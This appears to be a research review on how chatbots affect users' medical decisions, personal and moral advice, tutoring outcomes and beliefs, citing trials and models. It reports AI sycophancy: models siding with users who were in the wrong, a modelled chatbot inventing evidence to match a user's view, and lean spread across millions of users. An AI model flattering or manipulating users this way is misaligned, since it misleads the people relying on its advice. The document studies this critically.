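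Tests without real users would have missed most of these failures. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right next step 57.3% of the time, well above real people's scores. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or none did. A scenario's score with simulated patients only weakly predicted how many real people would choose the right next step, and didn't predict at all how many would name a relevant condition. Medical exam questions were no better at predicting how real people would do. Models that scored above 80% on the questions about a topic sometimes had users who scored below 20%.

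The participants weren't ill, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone who is actually in pain knows where it hurts without rereading a scenario, but may be frightened and think less clearly.

### Stronger models and better questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, and current models are much more capable. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers says that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* describes a 2026 test in which OpenAI's health chatbot missed some of the most urgent referrals. This result is a reason for caution about newer systems, but researchers would have to repeat the trial with people using current models to find out whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed.

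Asking better questions may help a chatbot more than having more medical knowledge. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their symptoms to one of five chatbots. One used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions and let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information, mostly by interviewing the user with standard medical questions or with questions they chose themselves. The researchers compared the chatbots' lists of five possible diagnoses with diagnoses that some participants had received from a clinician, and counted a list as accurate if it included the clinician's diagnosis. The four that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead.

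So when a user tells a chatbot too little, the chatbot is often partly at fault for not asking for more. This result comes from Google's study of its own system and concerns the diagnoses the chatbots offered, not what users decided. Even an accurate list of five possible diagnoses leaves the user to choose among them, which Bean and colleagues' participants found hard.

People with medical training seem better able to make that choice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those who could use a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who couldn't. The cases differed from those in the British trial, so training may not fully explain the difference in results.

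### Appropriate reliance

Advice, good or bad, has little effect on someone who ignores it. Users need *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The accuracy of their decisions alone doesn't measure this, because a user may be right without any help.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how an AI system's answers affected the decisions of 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers and cited sources of an AI system called CORA and could revise their own answers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. To measure how well the doctors judged when to rely on CORA, the researchers looked only at questions where either the doctor's first answer or CORA's answer was right, but not both.

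| | Doctor ended up right | Doctor ended up wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first | 110 | 61 | 171 |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first | 31 | 17 | 48 |

The doctors accepted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted incorrect advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Always following CORA would have scored 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and never following it would have reversed those scores. The doctors were therefore using some judgement, but they made the wrong choice in more than a third of cases, both when the advice was correct and when it was incorrect.

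Yet the doctors would have been more accurate without that judgement. The published counts imply that CORA answered 87.5% of their questions correctly, so a doctor who copied every answer would have beaten the 82.6% that doctors and CORA achieved together. An assessor who measured only accuracy would therefore recommend always copying CORA. That would be a poor habit to teach, because the doctor would have no way of noticing errors when using a less accurate system later, or when asking CORA about something it handles badly.

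The doctors relied heavily on the citations. When they thought a source supported a correct answer, they adopted it in 93 of 121 cases, compared with 17 of 50 when they saw no support. But when they thought a source supported an incorrect answer, they kept their own correct one in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the supporting sources were not assigned at random, so a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. Still, it is worrying that checking the evidence, as a careful user should, was associated with the worst mistakes.

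Members of the public also respond to the reasons they are given. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI system's moral advice if it came with a bad justification. This is encouraging, but it would not protect people from a system that writes good justifications for bad advice.

### Following advice about one's own life

Personal advice often has no correct answer, so researchers have to ask people what they did and how they felt. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind, done for the UK's AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o. The rest, chosen at random, talked with it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6%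 of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

In the baseline group, who had talked about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which makes the 75.6% figure less striking. The comparison is rough, because trying a new recipe is easier than confronting a manager. But it suggests that part of the 75.6% reflects how willing people are to try things, or to tell researchers that they have. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised that figure slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

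People followed high-stakes advice in more than 60% of cases, about as often as trivial advice. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users aren't adjusting their reliance to the possible consequences. They may be right, but the rates at which people followed advice aren't enough to show it. The researchers found that harmful advice was very rare (0.09% of the model's messages, which they blocked) and no more common when the stakes were high. If the high-stakes advice was as sound as the rest, it was reasonable to follow it as often.

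Following the advice didn't make people measurably better off than talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group, so the content of the advice probably wasn't the reason. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

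The advice may still have been useful. Both groups talked with GPT-4o, so the trial can't show how either would have fared with a friend's advice or none. General well-being is also an imprecise measure of whether advice helped. A woman who gets good advice about asking for a pay rise may be no happier three weeks later, particularly if she is still waiting for an answer. Researchers could instead ask people beforehand what they hope to achieve and check later whether they have achieved it.

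### Advice that takes the user's side

Advice can also go wrong by agreeing with the person who asks for it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

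Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured how such replies affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards they answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated difference between those who talked with the sycophantic chatbot and those with the critical one.

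| Rating | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| I was in the right | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Would use it again for similar questions | +0.61 |

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The effects on how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to make amends were larger there. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. A warm, human-like tone made no difference to these effects. Neither did telling people whether the reply came from a person or an AI system, although they thought less of a reply when they believed that an AI system had written it.

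The imagined disputes give the clearest evidence on whether sycophancy led to worse decisions, because the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. In the real disputes, nobody knew who was at fault. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the critical chatbot may have given them the worse advice, since it was set up to disapprove of them whatever had happened. More apologies don't show that its advice was better, because a chatbot that criticised everyone would also get more of them. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore show that the two kinds of reply have different effects, but not how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism.

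A better experiment would use disputes that independent judges have already assessed from both sides, including some where the user was at fault and some where they weren't. A good adviser would make the users at fault more willing to apologise without changing how willing the others were. This applies the same idea of appropriate reliance to moral advice.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

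Developers constantly collect users' ratings, but a high rating can reflect sycophancy rather than good advice. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot that took their side, and some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their view. Users are badly placed to judge whether a reply is objective, because they can't compare it with what a candid adviser would have told them. Training on user ratings also seems to have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

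Ratings are no better as a measure of effects. In the medical trial, people who had used GPT-4o chose the right next step no more often than the baseline group and named fewer relevant conditions, but they were more likely to recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions. Nobody had told them the right answers. Similarly, a patient who rates a conversation as soon as it ends doesn't yet know whether the drug will suit her.

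Expert ratings remove some of these problems but not all. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit, and preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. GPT-4o was also the model whose personal advice improved people's well-being no more than a chat about hobbies did. These findings are compatible, because advice can be better than a stranger's and still change little, but an assessor who had only the experts' rankings might have expected a larger benefit.

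Satisfaction ratings are more informative when people have had time to see the results and there is a baseline to compare against. Luettgau and colleagues asked participants weeks later whether following the advice had made them feel better. Their answers were no more favourable than the hobby group's, a result consistent with the well-being questionnaires.

### How much an adviser has to answer for

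Someone who judges by conduct can accept all of this and still say that a bad decision doesn't prove the advice was bad. A doctor isn't to blame when a patient hides a symptom or ignores a clear warning. If developers were held responsible for every bad decision, they would also have a reason to make chatbots send everyone to hospital. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence of such excessive caution, but they recommend watching for it as more people use these systems.

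As with the calorie advice, this reply is weaker once a developer knows about a common problem and could prevent it. Doctors learn to interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and Breda and colleagues found that a chatbot can do something similar. A developer that has seen this evidence can't blame missing information entirely on its users.

An experiment could help to divide the responsibility by changing one step at a time. Suppose researchers give the same scenarios to four random groups of people, each with a different adviser:

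| Adviser | Right decisions per 100 people |
|---|---|
| The present chatbot | 44 |
| The same chatbot, but it asks about symptoms first | 54 |
| As above, and it ends with one clear recommendation | 63 |
| An experienced nurse, by text message | 70 |

With the present chatbot, 56 people in 100 decide badly. The developer could prevent 19 of these mistakes with changes it already knows how to make, and would need a good reason for not making those changes. The nurse prevents another 7, so those aren't simply the users' fault either, even if nobody yet knows how to build a chatbot that does as well. Even a good human adviser wouldn't prevent the remaining 30.

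To find out why, the researchers could give nurses the full text of the scenarios. If the nurses then made the right decision 90 times in 100, about 10 of the 30 mistakes would be due to the difficulty of the cases and about 20 to the exchange between the adviser and the user. The researchers could also ask each user to repeat the recommendation in her own words before she decides. If she can't, the adviser probably needs to explain it better. If she repeats it correctly and decides against it, the decision is much more clearly her own. In real life it might also be the right one, because she knows things about herself that no scenario includes.

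## Whether helpful tutoring leads to learning

A tutor has succeeded only if the pupil can later manage alone, whereas a patient who gets a clear recommendation from a chatbot doesn't need to be able to work it out herself next time. If a chatbot solves an equation for a pupil, she gets a better mark for her homework but loses the practice it was meant to give her, which can lower her marks later.

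### Performance, retention and transfer

Suppose a pupil is learning to find the equation of a straight line. Her *performance with help* is how well she does while the chatbot is available. Her *retention* is how well she does on similar problems later, without the chatbot. Her *transfer* is how well she does, also without it, on a new kind of problem, such as finding where two lines cross. Tutoring software records performance with help automatically, but the pupil will need retention and transfer in her exams.

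Even without AI, a study method can improve performance in the short term but lead to worse retention. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a passage, then either reread it or write down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the passage recalled more of it (81% compared with 75%), but a week later they recalled less (42% compared with 56%). A test given too soon can therefore favour the method that is worse for retention, even if students take the test without help.

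Many trials report gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. With a gain of 0.2 SD, a pupil in the middle of her year group would score higher than about 58% of it.

### Two chatbots in school mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without notes or devices. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

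The school had put most pupils into classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three kinds of help during practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had either GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model (GPT-4) but was instructed to ask what the pupil had already tried, begin with small hints and never give the full solution. GPT Tutor was also given the correct solution to each problem and the teachers' notes on common mistakes. The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated from the estimated effects.

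| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by almost half but lowered exam scores by 17% (5.4 points, or about 0.2 SD). A simpler comparison that Bastani and colleagues had registered in advance put the loss at 3.5 points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points below the textbook group to 2 points above it. As *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, this means that the safeguards removed a harm, not that pupils learned more than they would have without AI.

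The pupils who had used GPT Base did worse in the exam than the textbook group, but they did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than the textbook group, although they hadn't. They also said they would give up almost four more minutes of exam time than the textbook group to have the AI's help. A school that chose software based on its pupils' opinions would probably have bought one of the chatbots.

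Copying seems to be the main reason for the loss. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", as many pupils had, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors lowered pupils' practice scores, but its errors of method didn't lower their scores on the matching exam problems. If pupils had been studying its solutions, they should have picked up some of its wrong methods. They also missed simple arithmetic errors, which suggests they weren't reading closely.

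The trial can't show which safeguard mattered, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions to work from. It also can't show what pupils remembered a month later, since they took each exam straight after practising.

### Tutors that did better

Kestin, Miller and colleagues got a much more favourable result in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025). They taught 194 physics students at Harvard about surface tension and fluid flow. Each student studied one topic with an AI tutor and the other in class, where students worked on problems together and the lecturer gave feedback. The main finding, as Liang summarises it in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, was that students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor, in less time.

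The Harvard tutor was similar in many ways to GPT Tutor. According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, the researchers gave it the same activities and feedback notes that they had prepared for the class, and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. But the two trials tested different uses of AI. In Turkey, pupils used AI to practise something a teacher had just reviewed, and the researchers compared them with pupils who practised from books. At Harvard, the AI tutor introduced new material, and the researchers compared it with a lesson taught at the pace of a whole class. The Harvard researchers recommend using AI tutoring to introduce material so that teachers can spend class time on harder work, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). They measured what students had learned straight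 after each lesson, so the doubled gain may not have lasted.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by a team from Google and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a trial that compared an AI tutor with human tutors over seven weeks of lessons. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. Pupils received help when they got the first question in a unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive prewritten hints and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, they also randomised whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted them for a human tutor to approve or change. The table gives the percentage of pupils who answered correctly after each kind of help.

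| | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

Tutoring helped pupils much more than hints did on the second try, but most of that advantage had gone by the next unit, where pupils met a new topic without having had any help on it. LearnLM's lead over human tutors there is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The next unit was also part of the same sequence of lessons, so it tested transfer but hardly tested retention.

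The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with at most one or two characters changed. Because the tutors supervised the model, the results reflect both their work and LearnLM's, and a pupil using LearnLM alone might have done worse. The results also come from the companies that made the products.

### Who does the work

Adults learning a skill at work have the same problem as pupils, but their chatbots are usually not designed to teach. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a programming library none of them had used. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete code on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

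The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it, a difference of 0.74 SD. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to find errors. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, because some spent many minutes writing questions to it.

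Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
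| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the two people with the best average had the assistant write their code. Getting the answer didn't stop them from learning, perhaps because they then studied it.

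*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that ordinary AI tools can improve learning. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. When tested without AI, those who had used it scored higher, both immediately and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

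This can be reconciled with the results from Turkey if the effect on learning depends on which part of the work the AI system takes over. The essay writers needed to learn about the topic, and AI let them spend less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. In mathematics and programming, the skill to be learned is solving the problem, so learners lose practice when a chatbot solves it for them. If so, an assessor would need to know what the learner is trying to learn before judging whether any piece of help is good or bad.

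A trial with chess players gives clearer evidence about help on request, because the researchers chose at random who could get it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes how Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed more than 200 students in chess clubs for three months. All the students got automatic tips at important moments in their games. Half could also ask for more help at any time, including the best next move. The students with this option improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those without it, and the gap remained weeks after training ended.

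The students with the option used it sparingly at first, but by the end they asked for the best move every three or four moves. Many knew this was bad for them. One said it "won't win me games against humans later on". Strong players overused the option too. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the automatic tips helped, but it does show that adding the option made people learn less.

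A pupil who finds a careful tutor's hints tiresome can open an ordinary chatbot instead. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, report signs that many do. They work for McGraw Hill, the publisher of the mathematics software ALEKS, and compared word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which aren't. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on the word problems fell by 26.9%. It fell by 31.3% among high-school pupils and didn't detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Trials that restrict pupils to one tutor, as in Turkey, may therefore overestimate how well its safeguards work at home.

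### A school year with an AI tutor

Longer trials have found smaller benefits. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) put Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, into daily remedial mathematics lessons at 18 American middle schools for two years. According to *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), it raised standardised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. In another study, Khan Academy's ordinary practice exercises, which don't use generative AI, raised scores by about 0.10 SD. Human tutoring had an average effect of 0.32 SD across 36 studies. A gain of 0.32 SD would move a pupil from the middle of her year group to above about 63% of it, while a gain of 0.07 SD would move her above about 53%.

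Differences between the studies may explain some of this gap, since standardised tests usually show smaller gains than tests on the topic just taught. But the comparison with ordinary exercises suggests that the pupils gained little from having a chatbot to talk to.

*StudentBench* (2026) is more encouraging. It measured the learning gains of 2,383 people who practised questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, with an AI tutor, an expert human tutor or no tutor. The gains with AI and human tutors were statistically equivalent, meaning that any difference was probably within a range the researchers had defined as too small to matter. One AI tutor produced these gains for about half a cent per percentage point, compared with $4.81 for a human. Adults preparing for an exam may be more willing to work with a tutor than teenagers in remedial lessons, which could partly explain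 why these results are better than Khanmigo's.

### Grading the teaching or the learning

Trials as long as Khanmigo's are too slow for testing every new model, so a developer might grade the tutor's conduct with a *rubric*, a list of things that good teachers do. MRBench, a benchmark from 2025, rates replies on eight points, including whether the tutor finds the pupil's mistake and whether it gives away the answer. A simple rubric might ask whether the tutor:

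- asks what the pupil has tried before explaining anything
- identifies the error that led to the wrong answer
- withholds the answer while the pupil can still find it

The trials only partly support these items. GPT Tutor followed all three and did less harm than GPT Base, but pupils learned no more with it than with a textbook. The chess trial supports withholding the answer, but the Harvard tutor eventually revealed answers and students learned a great deal with it. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that beginners often learn more from studying worked solutions than from struggling with the same problems alone.

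The tutors who supervised LearnLM objected on practical grounds to asking one question after another. Their most common reason for changing its drafts (44.3% of changes) was to adjust the pace, usually because pupils were getting frustrated. One tutor described LearnLM continuing to question a pupil who already had the right answer and wanted to leave. The draft would score higher than the tutor's correction on a strict rubric.

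No published trial seems to have scored a range of AI tutors with a rubric and then checked whether the scores predict what pupils can do alone weeks later. *StudentBench* comes closest, comparing AI tutors on both conversational teaching and learning gains. In its quantitative sessions, people whose tutor replied faster sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice questions right, and those who got more right learned more. These correlations don't show that faster replies cause learning, since able students may send more messages, get more questions right and learn more anyway. If faster replies do cause learning, an assessor would have to add speed to her rubric, although few people would think of it as part of good teaching.

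Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, illustrate how hard it is to tell from students' use of an AI tutor whether it helps them learn. They gave some of 148 students an AI tutor for mathematical proofs, and these students did better on their homework, but they had the tutor's help while doing it. Students who more often used the tool that reviewed their proofs also got higher marks in the final exam, but they chose how often to use it, so the tool may not explain the higher marks.

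### What happened with human teachers

Schools have faced the same choice for decades between judging teachers by watching their lessons and judging them by how much their pupils improve. The largest attempt to compare the two methods was the Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation. Trained observers used several rubrics to score videos of lessons by about 1,300 American teachers. In 2012 Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger reported that teachers with higher scores tended to raise pupils' test results more, but the correlations were mostly between about 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the rubric and the subject.

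This relationship is weak. Of 100 teachers in the top half on the rubric, 50 would also be in the top half for pupils' gains if the rubric were useless, about 53 if the correlation were 0.1, and about 60 if it were 0.3.

The correlation is weak partly because the measurements are unreliable. A teacher may have a bad day, two observers may disagree about the same lesson, and a class may improve for reasons unrelated to its teacher. An assessor of AI tutors can avoid much of this by scoring thousands of conversations and assigning pupils at random, so the correlation could be higher for AI tutors. But a developer can also train a model to do exactly what the rubric describes, which no school can do with its teachers, and the model might then learn to ask questions that sound thoughtful but don't help pupils learn.

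### Two tutors with opposite rankings

Suppose a school tries two AI tutors, each with 100 pupils. The questioning tutor never gives an answer and responds to every mistake with another question. The worked-example tutor lets a pupil try once, shows her a full solution if she fails, and then sets a similar problem for her to solve alone. An assessor scores both tutors' conversations with the three-item rubric, and all 200 pupils take a test without help four weeks later.

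| | Questioning tutor | Worked-example tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an attempt first | 95% | 85% |
| Identifies the error | 80% | 75% |
| Withholds the answer | 95% | 20% |
| **Rubric average** | **90%** | **60%** |
| Pupils who keep using it | 60 | 90 |
| Their average on the delayed test | 65% | 60% |
| Average of pupils who gave up | 40% | 40% |
| **Average of all 100 pupils** | **55%** | **58%** |

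The questioning tutor scores much higher than the worked-example tutor on the rubric but lower on the test, because 40 of its 100 pupils got fed up and stopped using it. Its average test score is (60 × 65 + 40 × 40) / 100 = 55. The pupils who kept using it did better than those who kept using the worked-example tutor, but this doesn't show that it teaches patient pupils better. The 60 who put up with all the questions were probably keener than average, and the worked-example tutor also kept many of the less keen pupils. The fair comparison is between all the pupils assigned to each tutor, whether or not they used it.

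The rubric could still help explain the result, because it shows what the tutors do differently. An assessor who saw both sets of figures might try a third tutor that asks one or two questions and then shows a solution.

### A trial to decide between the grades

Comparing two products like this leaves too many explanations open, since they may differ in a dozen ways. Researchers could learn more by making eight versions of one tutor, from every combination of three choices:

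1. The tutor insists on an attempt before it helps, or helps straight away.
2. It has checked solutions and notes on common mistakes, or has to work from its own knowledge.
3. It never gives the answer, or gives it after two failed attempts.

They would assign pupils to the versions at random, with another group using only a textbook. After a month, everyone would take a supervised test with familiar and new problems. Supervision matters because in early pilots for the programming study, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

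Every pupil who used the tutor would help to test all three choices. Half of them would have a version that requires an attempt, for instance, and each of the other two choices would be equally common in both halves. With about 3,100 pupils using the tutor, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 SD from any one choice. It would also separate the two explanations for GPT Tutor's results, since some pupils would have a tutor that was supplied with checked solutions but also gave them the answers.

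The researchers could then check whether the behaviour that earns marks on the rubric also raised scores on the delayed test. If it did, a developer could reasonably rely on the rubric between trials. If withholding the answer earns marks but makes no difference to test scores a month later, the developer should trust the test and remove that item from the rubric.

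## Effects that show only over time or across many users

The trials of tutoring and advice followed hundreds or thousands of people, mostly for a few weeks. Some harms may be too small for such a trial to detect, or may take months to develop. Others might affect a whole population without leaving any one user worse off. An assessor who checked conversations one at a time could approve every one and still miss these harms.

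### Small shifts among many users

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, 1% of them ask it about a pension reform, and its answers lean slightly in favour. If support for the reform rises by 2 percentage points among the people who ask, the number who change their minds is:

1,200,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 240,000

Most experiments would miss a shift in support of 2 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups extends more than 4 points either way. Researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Reading a single transcript might not reveal the chatbot's lean either, because the lean could consist only of which argument the chatbot mentions first.

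Human advisers have biases too, but they don't all have the same one. Say the same 12 million people consult 1,000 advisers with 12,000 clients each, and each adviser moves 2% of his clients towards his own view. If each adviser is equally likely to be for or against the reform, 240,000 people still change their minds, but most of the changes cancel out, typically leaving a net shift of about 240 × √1,000, or 7,600 people. With one chatbot, all 240,000 move the same way, which could decide a close national vote.

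Shared errors are also harder to notice. If three friends each get the right answer 80% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three repeat the answer of the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are.

The same arithmetic applies to good influence. A chatbot that corrected a common mistake about vaccines could leave 240,000 people better informed. Scale is therefore a reason to measure small effects carefully, but it doesn't make them harmful. Someone who judges an AI system by its conduct can check thousands of answers for a consistent lean, as in the tests for even-handedness.

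### Belief offloading

Regular use might also change how people form their beliefs. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, treat belief offloading as a special case of *cognitive offloading*, which means using one's body or surroundings to spare mental effort, for instance by saving a password on a computer. They set three conditions for it:

- **Uptake:** the person adopts a belief at least partly because of what the system told her.
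- **Formation:** she reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Integration:** the belief goes on guiding her later, in other situations.

In one example, a woman asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with her partner. If it only helps with the wording, she has offloaded a writing task. But it may also suggest that the partner is inconsiderate. If she then starts an argument because she believes he doesn't respect her, and lets that belief guide later decisions about the relationship, she meets all three conditions, even though the transcript would contain only one mild remark about him.

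Guingrich and colleagues present all three conditions as necessary, but later say that the first two may be enough. This affects how long a study must run, because a study of integration has to last weeks or months, while a study of the other two could finish in a day.

A more serious problem is that the conditions also describe ordinary learning. A patient would meet them if her doctor told her that a painkiller weakens her medication, and she avoided the painkiller and remembered the advice for years. Guingrich and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between delegation and offloading. Someone delegates if she has the system collect the arguments and then decides for herself. She offloads if she holds a belief mainly because the system endorses it, or keeps it because the system keeps affirming it.

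An experiment could separate these cases. People would first form a view on a low-stakes question with a chatbot's help. Some weeks later, the chatbot would give a random half of them the opposite verdict without any new reasons. If many in that half switched, their belief had depended on the chatbot's endorsement.

Relying on an AI system for one belief can also affect others. If a chatbot persuades someone that a certain newspaper is reliable, she may later pick up dozens of beliefs from it, none of which appear in any conversation with the chatbot.

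Guingrich and colleagues offer concepts rather than data, and there is little evidence about people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a survey by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. The survey relied on people's own reports of their use and measured everything at one time, so weaker critical thinkers may simply have used AI more. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) notes that little research exists on gradual harm to individuals.

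Offloading might also harm people other than the user. The working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) explores this with an economic model. Someone deciding how to invest needs general knowledge about shares and bonds as well as knowledge of her own finances. People usually learn both together, as the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains, and their learning adds to the general knowledge that everyone shares. If an AI system gives each investor good personal advice, she has less reason to learn, so she contributes less. Every conversation could leave its user better off while the shared stock of knowledge shrinks. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much people cut back on learning, and on whether research and other sources replace what they would have contributed.

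### How a rational user could spiral into a false belief

Some people have become convinced of extraordinary falsehoods over weeks of talking with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Many observers blame sycophancy, and Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to find out whether it could be enough on its own. Their simulated user is an *ideal Bayesian*, who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given what she assumes about the chatbot. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe. Each round goes like this:

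1. She states one of the two views, with a probability equal to her confidence in it.
2. The chatbot looks at two new facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view she just stated, and invents it if necessary.
4. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and updates her belief.

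A report that points to danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5), so it multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. A report that points to safety divides those odds by 1.5. She starts at even odds, and the table shows how her belief changes with a surplus of reports pointing to danger.

| Surplus of reports pointing to danger | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Confidence |
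|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

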